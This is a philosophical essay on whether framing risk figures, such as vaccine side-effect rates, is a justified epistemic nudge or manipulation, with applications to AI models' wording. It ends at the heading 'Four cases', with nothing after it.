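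Even a complete description has to use some vocabulary. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested whether that vocabulary affects decisions by asking 1,697 US adults to make choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. In the disease problem, a complete description of the safe programme could say that some people "are saved" and the rest "are not saved", or that some "do not die" and the rest "die". Earlier studies had mostly found that the framing effect vanishes when the descriptions of both options include the good and the bad outcomes. A 2024 experiment had found an effect, but with only 97 people in the relevant comparison. DeKay planned for 480 and still found the effect. Giving both outcomes is therefore not enough to make a description neutral, although it may well be less slanted than giving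 one.

Plain numbers aren't neutral either. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making for prostate specific antigen* describes a study in which patients chose between two equally effective medicines. Fifty-seven per cent chose the one whose benefit was given in relative terms, and 15 per cent chose the one whose benefit was given in absolute terms. For example, if a medicine cuts a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the relative reduction is 50 per cent and the absolute reduction is 1 in 1,000.

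Frequencies such as "1 in 1,000" avoid that exaggeration, but the writer still has to count either the harmed or the unharmed. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) divided 500 undergraduates into ten groups to test positive and negative versions of five kinds of framing on medical decisions. All five kinds had a significant effect. The size of the numbers might matter too. "1 in 1,000" and "1,000 in a million" are the same rate, but the second may bring a thousand injured people to mind.

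An icon display, such as a grid of 1,000 small figures with one coloured red, shows the proportions of harmed and unharmed people together. This could reduce the influence of the wording. But a designer still has to decide which figures to colour and what the caption should say, and a single red figure in a grey crowd may attract more attention than the other 999. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a display is more neutral than a sentence with both wordings, and the answer may differ between displays.

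Even a complete or numerical format can sway people. To judge a nudge, though, it would be enough to find an answer that sways people less than the alternatives, and a two-sided answer is a reasonable place to start.

### Five comparison cases for an assistant

An assistant's reassuring answer about a vaccine could be compared with at least five things:

- the answer it gives by default
- the same facts in the opposite frame
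- the same facts in both frames
- the text from which it took the figure, such as a patient leaflet
- no assistant at all.

The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict on the nudge. In this invented example, 70 of every 100 users form a true belief after the positive frame, and the alternatives perform as follows.

| Comparison case | True beliefs per 100 users | Difference made by the positive frame | Veridicality Condition |
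|---|---|---|---|
| Negative frame | 55 | +15 | Met |
| No assistant | 60 | +10 | Met |
| Both frames | 75 | −5 | Not met |

The opposite frame is the easiest alternative to test. Both answers contain the same facts, so any difference in the results must come from the wording. But it is a weak standard for justifying a nudge, because any nudge looks good next to a bad enough alternative. In the table, the negative frame leaves users worse informed than if they had never asked. A third wording that produced 58 true beliefs would do better than the negative frame but still worse than no assistant.

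Comparing the answer with no assistant avoids this but mixes two effects. Users who ask the assistant learn the rate of side effects and also read it in a reassuring form, and the figure alone might explain the rise from 60 to 70. The comparison could justify answering the question without justifying the frame. The result also depends on what people already believe. The review *Framing social policy preferences* describes a study of Americans' views on privatising Social Security, the public pension system. People who read about a predicted gain in income differed from a control group that received no information, but those who read about an equivalent loss didn't. The researchers suggested that many respondents already expected losses, so the loss frame had little left to change.

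A developer considering a change would naturally compare the nudge with the assistant's default answer. That comparison suits a new change but gives odd results for an established practice. The default may well use the positive frame already, in which case the nudge is identical to it and can't produce more true beliefs. A frame that was justified when the developer introduced it would then stop meeting the Veridicality Condition once it became routine. The default also has no special authority, since it may be a wording that nobody chose.

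The source text is the most relevant comparison when a user has asked for a summary. If the leaflet leads with the one person harmed and the summary leads with the 999 unharmed, the assistant has changed the leaflet's emphasis. But the source also has a frame, which lawyers may have chosen to protect the manufacturer. It is usually longer than the summary too, so users who read it would see different evidence as well as different wording.

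This difficulty isn't unique to assistants. Druckman points out that identifying manipulation requires knowing what people would have preferred "under other, often ill-defined circumstances". Miyazono's two conditions also leave the comparison case undefined, and both need to use the same one. Otherwise a developer could compare the nudge with the negative frame to show a gain in true beliefs, then with something else to show no loss of rationality. The choice of comparison matters because some users who never ask the assistant, for example, may have no opinion about the vaccine, and so no irrational belief about it. Compared with not asking, a frame could easily pass the first condition by giving these users a true belief, but fail the second because they hold it irrationally.

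The best comparison depends on what someone wants to know. To find out what effect the wording has, it makes sense to keep the facts the same and compare the nudge with both the opposite frame and a two-sided answer. To decide whether the developer was justified in using the wording, it makes sense to compare it with other answers the developer could have provided about as easily. On the invented figures, the positive frame would not be justified, because an answer with both wordings is only a few words longer and leaves more users with a true belief.

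### Withholding facts or teaching people to read risks

The alternative to the nudge that Miyazono discusses at length is withholding the rare side effects. His two main objections are that withholding restricts inquiry and that the remaining information still has a frame. A defender of withholding could answer the second objection by removing all information that needs a frame. Miyazono thinks this would leave the public with very little, which would worsen both the restriction on inquiry and the risk of conspiracy theories. He accepts that framing may also have unintended consequences, and that whether framing or withholding produces more true beliefs is an open empirical question.

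Withholding facts would be especially hard for an assistant. A user who has heard nothing about side effects can ask about them, and the assistant would then have to disclose what it had left out, refuse to answer or lie. She might also find the figure elsewhere and trust the assistant less. For the vaccine question, withholding is a poor alternative, so showing that a frame is better than withholding does little to justify the frame.

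Teaching people to read risks is a more serious alternative to the nudge. Till Grüne-Yanoff and Ralph Hertwig (2016) contrast nudges with "boosts", which aim to strengthen people's ability to make decisions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer similarly wrote in 2015 that "the true alternative to nudging is education". Miyazono lists both proposals in a footnote as rational interventions but doesn't compare them with framing in detail. His replies about withholding don't easily apply to boosts, because a boost leaves every fact available. A boost also has to be worded in some way, but it aims to make users less dependent on wording.

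An assistant could offer a boost by explaining, in two sentences, that "999 in 1,000 unharmed" and "1 in 1,000 harmed" describe the same risk, and that the figure means little until the user compares it with the danger of the disease. A user who understood this could apply it to the next medicine she asked about, whereas the reassuring frame helps with one question at most.

However, boosts depend on users' attention. Suppose 50 of 100 users read the explanation and 45 of them reach the right conclusion, while the other 50 skim it and only 20 of them do. The boost then yields 65 true beliefs, fewer than the 70 from the positive frame, but it leaves some users better able to judge the next question. The Veridicality Condition, applied to a single belief, doesn't count that benefit. A developer would need to follow users over several questions to see whether it makes up for the five true beliefs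 lost.

### Is a nudge justified when something better was available?

Miyazono grants that a nudge that meets both conditions still can't be justified when there is an obviously better option. Someone who uses a bias to influence you without asking needs a reason to prefer that to a straightforward explanation. One could object that people are often permitted to do less than the best, and that a friend who gives you adequate directions hasn't wronged you by not drawing a map. But the friend isn't using a bias to influence you.

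The requirement should cover only options that were really available. A long lesson in probability is no use to someone who wants a one-line answer from a voice assistant while waiting at a clinic, and a developer can't be expected to test every possible sentence. A two-sided answer does count as available, because it is short and easy to think of. If it produces at least as many true beliefs with less distortion, there is little reason to use the one-sided frame.

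The case is harder when the two-sided answer produces fewer true beliefs than the positive frame, say 65 per 100 instead of 70, but leaves users' confidence closer to what the evidence supports. Compared with the two-sided answer, the positive frame then meets the Veridicality Condition but fails the other condition, if that condition is measured by degree. Miyazono's conditions therefore don't justify the frame, and a developer who still wanted to use it would have to argue that five more true beliefs per 100 are worth the distortion in users' confidence.

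## Is a belief moved by a frame irrational, and can it be knowledge?

Miyazono assumes in the second condition that wording can make a belief irrational, as when Ken trusts a vaccine because he heard a figure in reassuring rather than alarming terms. But speakers rarely choose their words at random. If a doctor could have used either wording and chose the alarming one, Ken might reasonably wonder why.

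### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener can often learn something from a frame that the words don't state. Psychologists call this information leakage. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson ran two experiments on speakers and two on listeners. Speakers describing a four-ounce cup with water up to the two-ounce line tended to call it half full if it had been empty before, and half empty if it had been full. When speakers reported the results of a medical treatment, they could say that 25 per cent of patients died or that 75 per cent survived, and their choice again depended on what they were comparing the result with. Listeners, who heard only the description, were good at working out the comparison. When told that a cup was half empty, they inferred that it used to be full.

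In 2006, Shlomi Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass of real water and an empty glass. They asked them to pour half the water into the empty glass and then move the "half-empty" glass. Both glasses now held the same amount, so the request fitted either, but most people moved the glass that had been full.

Sher and McKenzie concluded that researchers had been using too simple a notion of equivalence. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is. But they convey the same information only if listeners can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them, and the experiments suggest that listeners can. A doctor's choice of wording about the vaccine may also be informative. If most vaccines caused severe side effects in 1 person in 100,000, a doctor might say "1 in 1,000 has them" to convey that this one is unusually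 risky. If an older vaccine had harmed 1 in 100, the same doctor might stress the 999 in 1,000 who are fine. Altay and Mercier consider their own results on vaccine wording compatible with this explanation.

Defaults can leak information too. In 2006, McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein found that when an option such as joining a pension plan or becoming an organ donor was the default, people tended to infer that policymakers recommended it. This inference was part of why people stuck with the default.

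### Does a nudge give people reasons?

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy draws the much stronger conclusion that well-designed nudges typically work by giving people reasons, so they bypass reasoning no more than a philosophical argument does. He counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to adjust what we believe or do to the strength of the reasons we meet, even if we are unaware of the process. A frame can be a reason because it works as an implicit recommendation, and following recommendations is often sensible.

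This challenges the idea that a belief is irrational whenever different wording would have changed it. Levy points out that nobody considers a choice irrational just because the person wouldn't have made it without a recommendation. Someone who trusts a vaccine because her doctor does would also have thought differently if the doctor had spoken differently.

One of Levy's examples is a study in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a CT scan. 54 per cent ordered one. When they read that another doctor had already ordered the scan but nobody had carried it out, 71 per cent let the order stand. The researchers treated this difference as a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about what those facts support. He is surely right that it is some evidence, though the study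 doesn't show whether it was strong enough to justify so large a difference.

Ballot papers are a harder case for Levy. Candidates at the top get slightly more votes, even where officials decide the order by lot and position is no guide to quality. Levy thinks voters probably take the order as a recommendation, a useful habit that misleads them here. On his account, a voter can be reasoning and still end up with a preference that nothing supports, so showing that a nudge works through reasoning doesn't show that the resulting belief is a good one.

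Gigerenzer reaches a similar conclusion from his account of ecological rationality, the view Miyazono sets aside. On this view, how rational a habit of thought is depends on how well it works in people's surroundings, so attending to frames is rational if speakers usually choose them for good reasons. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer objects to justifying nudging by people's lack of rationality, because this blames individuals for problems that institutions help to create and makes education look hopeless. He does not object to nudging itself.

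Critics of ecological rationality, such as the psychologist Keith Stanovich, argue that it confuses what is useful with what is rational. A belief could help Ken survive even if he has no good reason to hold it. Levy's argument doesn't depend on the ecological view, though, because a recommendation can count as evidence even under the ordinary view that people should believe what their evidence supports.

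The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) defends some framing effects without appealing to hidden recommendations. His example is Macbeth, who would rather do his duty to the king than murder him, but would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be reasonable, because each description draws attention to something that matters in a difficult decision.

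Bermúdez's argument does little to defend frames that target belief, because a person who can consistently value both loyalty and ambition can't consistently believe that a vaccine is both safe and unsafe by the same standard. He also distinguishes cases like Macbeth's from the disease problem, where he thinks the frame simply primes a response. His argument applies better to someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, who may care both about avoiding a small risk and about protecting other people.

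### Miyazono's replies

Miyazono argues that if information leakage explains the whole effect of a frame, then the frame changes the evidence and isn't an epistemic nudge. Levy's argument would then show that Ken isn't irrational, but it wouldn't defend nudging. Whether a frame counts as evidence affects how to judge its use, since someone who supplies evidence has to worry about whether it is misleading.

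Miyazono also doubts that leakage explains the whole effect. McKenzie wrote that "at least some" of the equivalent frames in the research leak information, and in their paper on defaults, he and his colleagues attributed the effect of defaults to leakage only "in part". If a bias causes the rest of the effect, some of the irrationality remains.

Grundmann gives further reasons to think that several causes are at work. Recent research suggests that defaults work partly through implicit recommendations, but also through effort and a preference for leaving things as they are. He imagines telling shoppers that a supermarket has placed its products at random. They could no longer take an eye-level position as a recommendation, yet he expects that they would still slightly favour the products there because those are easier to reach. He adds that a loss frame works in hypothetical cases where nobody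 is offering testimony. This point is less convincing, because people who read a hypothetical case in an experiment know that someone wrote it and may wonder why the writer chose those words.

Levy prefers his account partly because it explains both defaults and frames, while laziness explains only defaults. Grundmann replies that a unified explanation isn't always more likely to be true, and compares its appeal to that of conspiracy theories. He is right that the effects could have different causes.

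Miyazono's remaining worry is that people may invent the recommendation afterwards. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the position of nylon stockings on a table influenced which pair people chose, but people explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Ken might similarly react to a cheerful wording and later say he had taken it as advice. This is a serious problem for studies that ask people why they chose something, including one of the experiments on defaults, but less of a problem for the experiment with the glasses, where participants showed how they understood "half-empty" by what they did. That experiment shows that people draw inferences from frames, but not that these inferences cause the framing effects found elsewhere.

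An experimenter could test this by showing some readers that a coin toss had decided the wording. Those readers could infer nothing about the writer's opinion from the frame. If their beliefs still differed between the two wordings, leakage could not explain the difference.

### Is the effect larger than the evidence?

Piedrahita and Vermaire accept Levy's point that quick, unreflective thinking can respond to reasons. They disagree with Grundmann, who says that mental shortcuts respond only to cues. His example is the shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. He says that one can't infer frequency from ease of recall. Piedrahita and Vermaire answer that, other things being equal, people encounter common things more often and so remember them more easily, which makes ease of recall some evidence of frequency, though far from proof.

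But as with the actor in the campaign advertisement, it isn't enough for a frame to supply some evidence. Its effect must also be in proportion to that evidence. This test doesn't require deciding whether the mental process behind the effect is rational in general.

To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose that a user who knows the vaccine's rate of side effects should have a credence of 0.70 that it is safe, before she considers the wording. She could still learn something from the wording about the speaker's overall assessment, which might reflect facts the speaker hasn't mentioned. How much she can learn depends on how such speakers usually choose their words.

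| Speaker's habit | Positive wording for safe vaccines | Positive wording for other vaccines | Warranted credence after positive wording | Warranted credence after negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording depends on safety | 90% of the time | 60% of the time | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Wording doesn't depend on safety | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. In the first row, the positive wording is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is safe as if it is not (90 divided by 60). The user's initial odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33 to 1. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 3.5 to 1, a credence of 0.78. If the wording actually raises her credence to 0.85, the increase is 0.07 too large. In the second row, the wording is equally likely whether or not the vaccine is safe, so the whole increase of 0.15 is unwarranted.

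The first row also shows that even a large framing effect can be rational. The two wordings justify credences that are 0.41 apart, mostly because this speaker rarely uses the negative wording for a safe vaccine. A researcher who found such a gap between two groups of readers would need to know what the readers had reason to believe about the speaker before concluding that anyone had made a mistake.

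Levy thinks people usually respond to nudges in proportion to the reasons the nudges provide. Piedrahita and Vermaire doubt this. They argue that if a default worked only as an implicit recommendation, it should have no more effect than an explicit recommendation. But opt-out policies have increased organ-donor registration more than official appeals have, and making green energy the default can be far more effective than asking customers whether they want it.

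This is good evidence that defaults do more than convey advice, but it may not show much about belief. Someone can agree with an appeal for donors and never fill in the form. Piedrahita and Vermaire themselves suggest that defaults may influence behaviour directly, without first changing beliefs. A user who reads a reassuring sentence about a vaccine has no form to fill in, so inertia can't explain her reaction in the same way.

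They also accept that the question is empirical. If people's beliefs hardly ever change by more than the evidence warrants, very few influences count as nudges on their definition. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is more optimistic about how people respond to nudges. He argues that a nudged person can reason well, because many mental shortcuts are good rules and she can set them aside when she sees a better way to think. On his view, she is irrational when she sticks to a shortcut after its usual justification has gone.

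### What does an assistant's wording reveal?

All of this assumes that the speaker's words reflect an assessment of the facts. An assistant's wording may do so indirectly. Language models learn from text that people wrote. If those people tended to describe safe medicines in reassuring terms and dangerous ones in alarming terms, a model could reproduce the pattern, and its choice of frame might then carry some information about a medicine's safety.

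But the wording could easily have another source. Developers may train a model to sound warm, so that it uses the positive frame for almost everything. A company that builds a service on the model may instruct it to present the company's products favourably. The user usually can't tell which source produced the wording. If she assumes that "999 in 1,000 are fine" was chosen as carefully as a doctor would choose it, when it is only a habit of style, she mistakenly infers a recommendation.

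It would be odd to call such a user irrational, because she is doing what works with people and may have no reason to think assistants are different. Levy's theory allows for this, since he thinks a nudge can give people bad reasons, as a lie does. The test of proportion is harder to apply. Her reaction may be in proportion to the evidence she reasonably thinks she has, but out of proportion to the evidence the wording actually provides. It seems fairest to judge her by the first standard and the developer by the second, since the developer is much better placed to know where the wording comes from.

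This is also a gap in Miyazono's conditions. A frame that misleads people who reason well doesn't increase the number of irrational beliefs, and if the vaccine happens to be safe, the frame may also increase the number of true ones. It could therefore meet both conditions while giving users a false impression of why they should be confident.

Some evidence suggests that people draw unwarranted conclusions from how a model writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. Length isn't a frame, however, because a longer explanation has different content. McKenzie's experiments did use equivalent frames, but the speakers were human.

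We can therefore only infer whether users treat an assistant's "999 in 1,000" as a recommendation. Many probably do, since the reply is conversational and answers their own question. Others may think that a chatbot has no opinions to reveal and ignore its choice of words. The coin-toss experiment would help here too, if researchers told one group that the assistant picked its wording at random and another that the wording reflected a review of the evidence.

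### Can a nudge give someone knowledge?

A belief can be true without being knowledge, as when someone guesses the winner of a race. Miyazono's Veridicality Condition requires only true beliefs. Grundmann asks whether a nudge can also give people knowledge, even when it works through a bias and offers them no reasons.

In his example, a popular politician called John commits murder, and a court convicts him on overwhelming evidence. His supporters are too loyal to accept the verdict. Alicia, who handles the court's public relations, decides to counter one bias with another. She tells the story of the trial so that John seems suspicious, and she picks photographs that make him look unpleasant, even ugly. Most of the supporters change their minds. One of them, Mia, now correctly believes that John is guilty, and the question is whether she knows it.

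Mia has good evidence from what she has heard about the trial, but she doesn't base her belief on it. She has replaced the hard question of whether John is guilty with the easier question of whether she likes him. Many philosophers would therefore say that she lacks knowledge, including evidentialists, who hold that a justified belief has to rest on good evidence, and virtue theorists, who think that knowledge has to come from the person's own competence.

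Grundmann reaches the opposite verdict by assuming that knowledge is safe belief, meaning a true belief from a method that couldn't easily have produced a false one. He also assumes that the method can include things outside the person's head. If Mia's method is just "reacting to unflattering pictures", her belief isn't safe, because a liar could have used such pictures against an innocent man. If her method is "being steered by Alicia", her belief may be safe, because Alicia wouldn't have steered her towards a falsehood.

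Grundmann supports the second assumption with a story about a man called Russell, who comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads an old clock. On odd dates, a demon stops the clock at 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell gets the right time every day, but Grundmann thinks Russell knows it only on even dates, when the clock is working. Nothing in Russell's head differs between odd and even dates, so the difference must lie in the clock. Grundmann admits that not everyone shares his intuition about the case.

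For Alicia's method to be safe, she typically has to know the truth, want Mia to believe it, and nudge systematically and effectively. Mia must also have no undefeated evidence against what she comes to believe. If Alicia had tossed a coin to decide whether to nudge people towards guilt or innocence, Mia's belief wouldn't have been knowledge, even if it had happened to be true. Grundmann presents his result as conditional on both assumptions, and he leaves open whether anyone should use such methods.

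### Objections from both sides

In 2021, the philosophers Jonathan Matheson and Valerie Joly Chock replied that the verdict about Mia makes knowledge too easy to get. Grundmann's theory implies that she would know John is guilty even without her evidence about the trial, as long as Alicia is reliable. They compare her with Norman, a character in an older thought experiment who is reliably clairvoyant but does not know it. Norman suddenly comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but from his own point of view he has no reason to think so.

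Grundmann answers that Norman does have a reason to doubt his belief, because it seems to him like a hunch, and people know that hunches are unreliable. He adds that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowing what you are thinking, doesn't seem to rest on evidence either. But the reply about Norman creates a difficulty for nudging. If Mia noticed that some ugly photographs had changed her opinion, she would have the same reason for doubt, so her knowledge would depend on her not realising how she got it.

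Matheson and Joly Chock also ask how broadly to describe the method. Alicia might be reliable when she nudges people about criminal trials and unreliable about everything else, so the verdict on Mia depends on which description is used, and philosophers disagree about how to choose. Anyone who applied Grundmann's theory to an assistant would face this problem in practice. A model might be reliable about vaccines and unreliable about tax law, and the next version might be different again, so "being steered by this assistant" could describe a safe method or an unsafe one.

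Their other objection supposes that Alicia's campaign fails with everyone except Mia. Grundmann requires the nudging to be systematic and effective, so Mia would lose her knowledge because other people weren't persuaded, which seems unfair. Grundmann replies that other people's errors can matter. If you look at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time, you don't know the time, partly because the clock misleads everyone else. He also says he could define the method separately for each person.

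The clock analogy doesn't quite answer the objection, because a stopped clock gives other people false beliefs, while an ineffective nudge leaves their beliefs as they were. By Grundmann's own definition, a method is unsafe only if it could easily produce false beliefs. A nudge that backfires is more worrying. Matheson and Joly Chock mention shocking photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, which made some people who doubted the danger more sure of their view. If a reassuring vaccine message had that effect on some users, it would count against the method in a way that having no effect would not.

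Levy argues more directly that a nudged belief can be knowledge. In his 2021 reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he describes nudging as a way of giving testimony, and people can gain knowledge from what others tell them. To explain Mia's case, he suggests that her negative feelings about John are a kind of testimony from herself. Grundmann objects that this is only a metaphor. The feelings may be a cue, but they aren't a reason to think John killed someone. If the testimony is instead Mia's own belief that he is guilty, she must already have formed that belief.

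Levy may be right that gut feelings are often trustworthy, but they are much less so when someone else has produced them by choosing the photographs. Mia might treat Alicia's choice as a sign of what the court thinks, but because she distrusts the court, that would give her little reason to change her mind. Levy's account fits people who trust their adviser better than it fits the loyal supporters in Grundmann's story.

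### Can the evidence still do the work?

Matheson and Joly Chock defend the idea that people can be nudged to knowledge. They think Grundmann conceded too much to evidentialists, and they offer two ways a nudged belief could still rest on evidence.

On some theories, a belief rests on evidence if the person thinks that the evidence supports it, whatever actually caused the belief. Mia's belief would then rest on evidence if the nudge also led her to think that the trial proved John's guilt. Grundmann rejects this because believing something for a reason means responding to that reason. Piedrahita and Vermaire give a strong counterexample in which a prosecutor exploits a juror's racism to convince him that a defendant is guilty, and the same racism makes the juror think that the evidence proves it. Even if the evidence is strong and the defendant is guilty, the juror doesn't know it.

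Matheson and Joly Chock propose instead that the evidence only has to be one important cause of the belief. Human beliefs almost always have some causes that aren't evidence, so a nudge might provide the final push without undermining the belief. This is most plausible when a person would have believed the truth from the start if not for a bias, and the nudge only helps the evidence overcome that bias.

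Grundmann finds this possibility interesting but doesn't think nudges usually work like that. In his example, the photographs would have convinced Mia even if she had never heard evidence against John. Piedrahita and Vermaire agree that a belief can still be knowledge despite some irrational influence, but only if the person's good reasons were enough without it. Suppose you tend to blame thieves whenever you lose something. You can still know that someone picked your pocket if you see it on security footage, because the footage would have convinced you anyway. But if the evidence leaves you undecided and you believe it was a thief only because of your prejudice, you don't know that it was.

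### Nudges that remove a distraction

Piedrahita and Vermaire propose a kind of nudge that avoids these problems. Imagine that you have good evidence for something and would normally believe it. Ada introduces an irrelevant distraction that would keep you from believing it. Zuzu removes the distraction before it has any effect, and you believe the truth because of your evidence. Zuzu has made the belief more likely without giving you any new reasons, so she has nudged you. Yet your belief is as well founded as if neither of them had interfered. You were lucky that Zuzu stepped in, but only in the way that a student is lucky to have enough oxygen while doing her homework.

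They call this an enabling nudge. It doesn't require someone like Ada, because distractions often arise without anyone intending them. Levy had earlier described something similar in *Nudges in a post-truth world*: "nudges to reason", which change minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. But Levy thinks nudges work by providing reasons, whereas an enabling nudge helps people use reasons they already have.

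Suppose a user wants to compare a vaccine with the disease it prevents. The vaccine causes severe problems in 1 person in 1,000, while the disease causes them in 1 in 50 of those who catch it. Some readers may be distracted because both figures begin with 1. An assistant could instead write "1 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000", which states the same facts but makes the difference easier to see.

One way to tell an enabling nudge from the kind Alicia used is to ask what effect it would have if the evidence were different. If the vaccine were more dangerous than the disease, giving both risks per 1,000 people would make that easier to see too, but Alicia's photographs would have made an innocent man look guilty. The reassuring frame has a similar weakness, because "950 in 1,000 have no severe side effects" sounds fairly good even though a vaccine that severely harmed 50 people in 1,000 would be alarming.

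This sets a higher standard than Miyazono's two conditions. A reassuring frame can meet both even if all the additional true beliefs come from its cheerful tone, as long as the comparison answer would have produced at least as many irrational beliefs. An enabling nudge must lead the user to believe something true because of the evidence, so that she has a good reason for her belief and is in a position to know it.

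An enabling nudge can still fail the Veridicality Condition. If the published trials of a vaccine were misleading, helping users to respond to them properly would lead more people to a false belief. Piedrahita and Vermaire don't claim that every enabling nudge is morally acceptable, or that no other kind is. Tidying up someone's evidence for her may be patronising, and she may lose a chance to learn how to do it herself. But they think enabling nudges have an advantage over other nudges, because they reduce the influence of people's irrational tendencies rather than exploiting them.

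## What separates a justified nudge from manipulation?

Miyazono's two conditions concern only the beliefs people end up with. People who feel manipulated usually object instead to what the other person wanted, what they hid or how they got their way. A frame could therefore meet both conditions and still be manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. In everyday speech, "manipulation" is a criticism, but some philosophers define it without assuming that it is always wrong. Philosophers also disagree about the definition.

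### Is manipulation always hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) applies this definition to the internet, where a manipulator uses technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting their weaknesses. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware" of it. The manipulator must also intend to hide it.

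Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that people can manipulate you even when they lead you to a better decision. In one of their examples, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you until you give in, you know what they are doing and the decision is still yours. But if other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay sober as a result, then on this view those friends have manipulated you.

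This account fits framing well. A user who reads "999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects" doesn't see that a developer chose those words for their effect on her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss a similar case, in which the state of Minnesota told its citizens that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping to persuade the rest to pay. The figure was true, but they consider the message plausibly manipulative if the state hid its purpose. By contrast, smokers can easily guess why there is a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet. Users might guess that a health service's assistant is trying to reassure them, but they might expect a general-purpose assistant simply to report the figure.

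The best-known counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a guilt trip. In *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* (2012), Barnhill imagines that Janice has booked a holiday and her father, Mike, wants her to cancel it. He keeps saying that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until Janice cancels out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply to such cases that a person who can't resist an open influence has been coerced, and a person who can resist but doesn't has acted on a bad reason. This reply is hard to accept because it means that nagging and guilt trips are never manipulative, though most people would say they are.

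Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), adds that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. A car salesman might ask a buyer to imagine how impressed her colleagues will be. If she sees through this, the account implies that he hasn't manipulated her, although he has done nothing differently. Klenk worries that policymakers would then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum partly avoid this problem by also criticising "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they succeed.

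### Does manipulation bypass reason?

Another common view is that manipulation bypasses people's reasoning. In its strongest form, the view counts only influences like subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this sets the bar too high, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip or peer pressure is still thinking about what to do.

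In Sunstein's weaker version, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently appeal to a person's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". A frame that changes a user's belief before she has thought about the figure would probably count. But if Levy is right that frames work as implicit recommendations, the user is reasoning when she responds to one, and it is less clear that the frame manipulates her.

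The philosopher Moti Gorin gives a counterexample to the idea that manipulation must bypass reason. A politician called Jones uses biblical references so that religious conservatives will think he is like them and vote for him. His strategy depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer from the references that he is like them.

Sunstein could answer that Jones doesn't engage their reasoning sufficiently. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out that how much engagement is sufficient is itself an ethical question. Sunstein thinks hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. If so, the rescuer presumably engaged the kidnapper's reasoning as much as she had to, so by Sunstein's definition she didn't manipulate him.

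### Making people fall short of ideals

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle compared manipulation to adjusting someone's "psychological levers". The three main levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Ideally, people attend to what is true and relevant, want what they think they have most reason to want, and have emotions that draw their attention to what matters. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals as the manipulator understands them.

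Noggle doesn't count every appeal to emotion as manipulation. If you describe starving children vividly to someone because you think he cares too little about them, you are trying to bring his feelings closer to the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counseling."

Barnhill thinks this account is nearly right but too broad. In one of her fictional examples, the adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that making "tough" decisions will help him win re-election. This might make Bush fall short of an ideal by being too self-interested, but Rove is only pointing out what Bush stands to gain. Barnhill therefore adds that manipulation makes people fall short in ways that typically, or probably in the circumstances, go against their own interests. The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits its target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his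 heart medicine.

Another of Gorin's examples, also about a politician, is a problem for both versions. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) retells the case of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win. She isn't trying to make anyone's beliefs worse, but Klenk thinks she is manipulating the voters because she cares only about what works. His *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential but argues that it fails. The politician is a debatable counterexample, though. If her arguments are sound, a voter who discovers her motive learns something unflattering about her but still has good reason to accept her conclusion.

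### Not caring whether people see the reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his account, a manipulator wants you to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons you have to do so. Klenk later changed "careless" to "indifferent", because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan meticulously.

On this view, manipulation is very common. Parents who get a small child into bed by whatever means work best count as manipulators, and so do officials who choose a default because it works better than an explanation. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

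Even so, the account may count too much as manipulation. One of Barnhill's examples is someone who asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way, which she doesn't think has to be manipulative. The person probably chose that manner because it was likely to work, without wondering whether it revealed any reasons. The account may also miss some manipulation. Klenk says it correctly classifies Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, but Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, and his fear is arguably a reason for her to stay. If he talks about his fear to make her see that reason, he isn't indifferent in Klenk's sense.

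### Four cases

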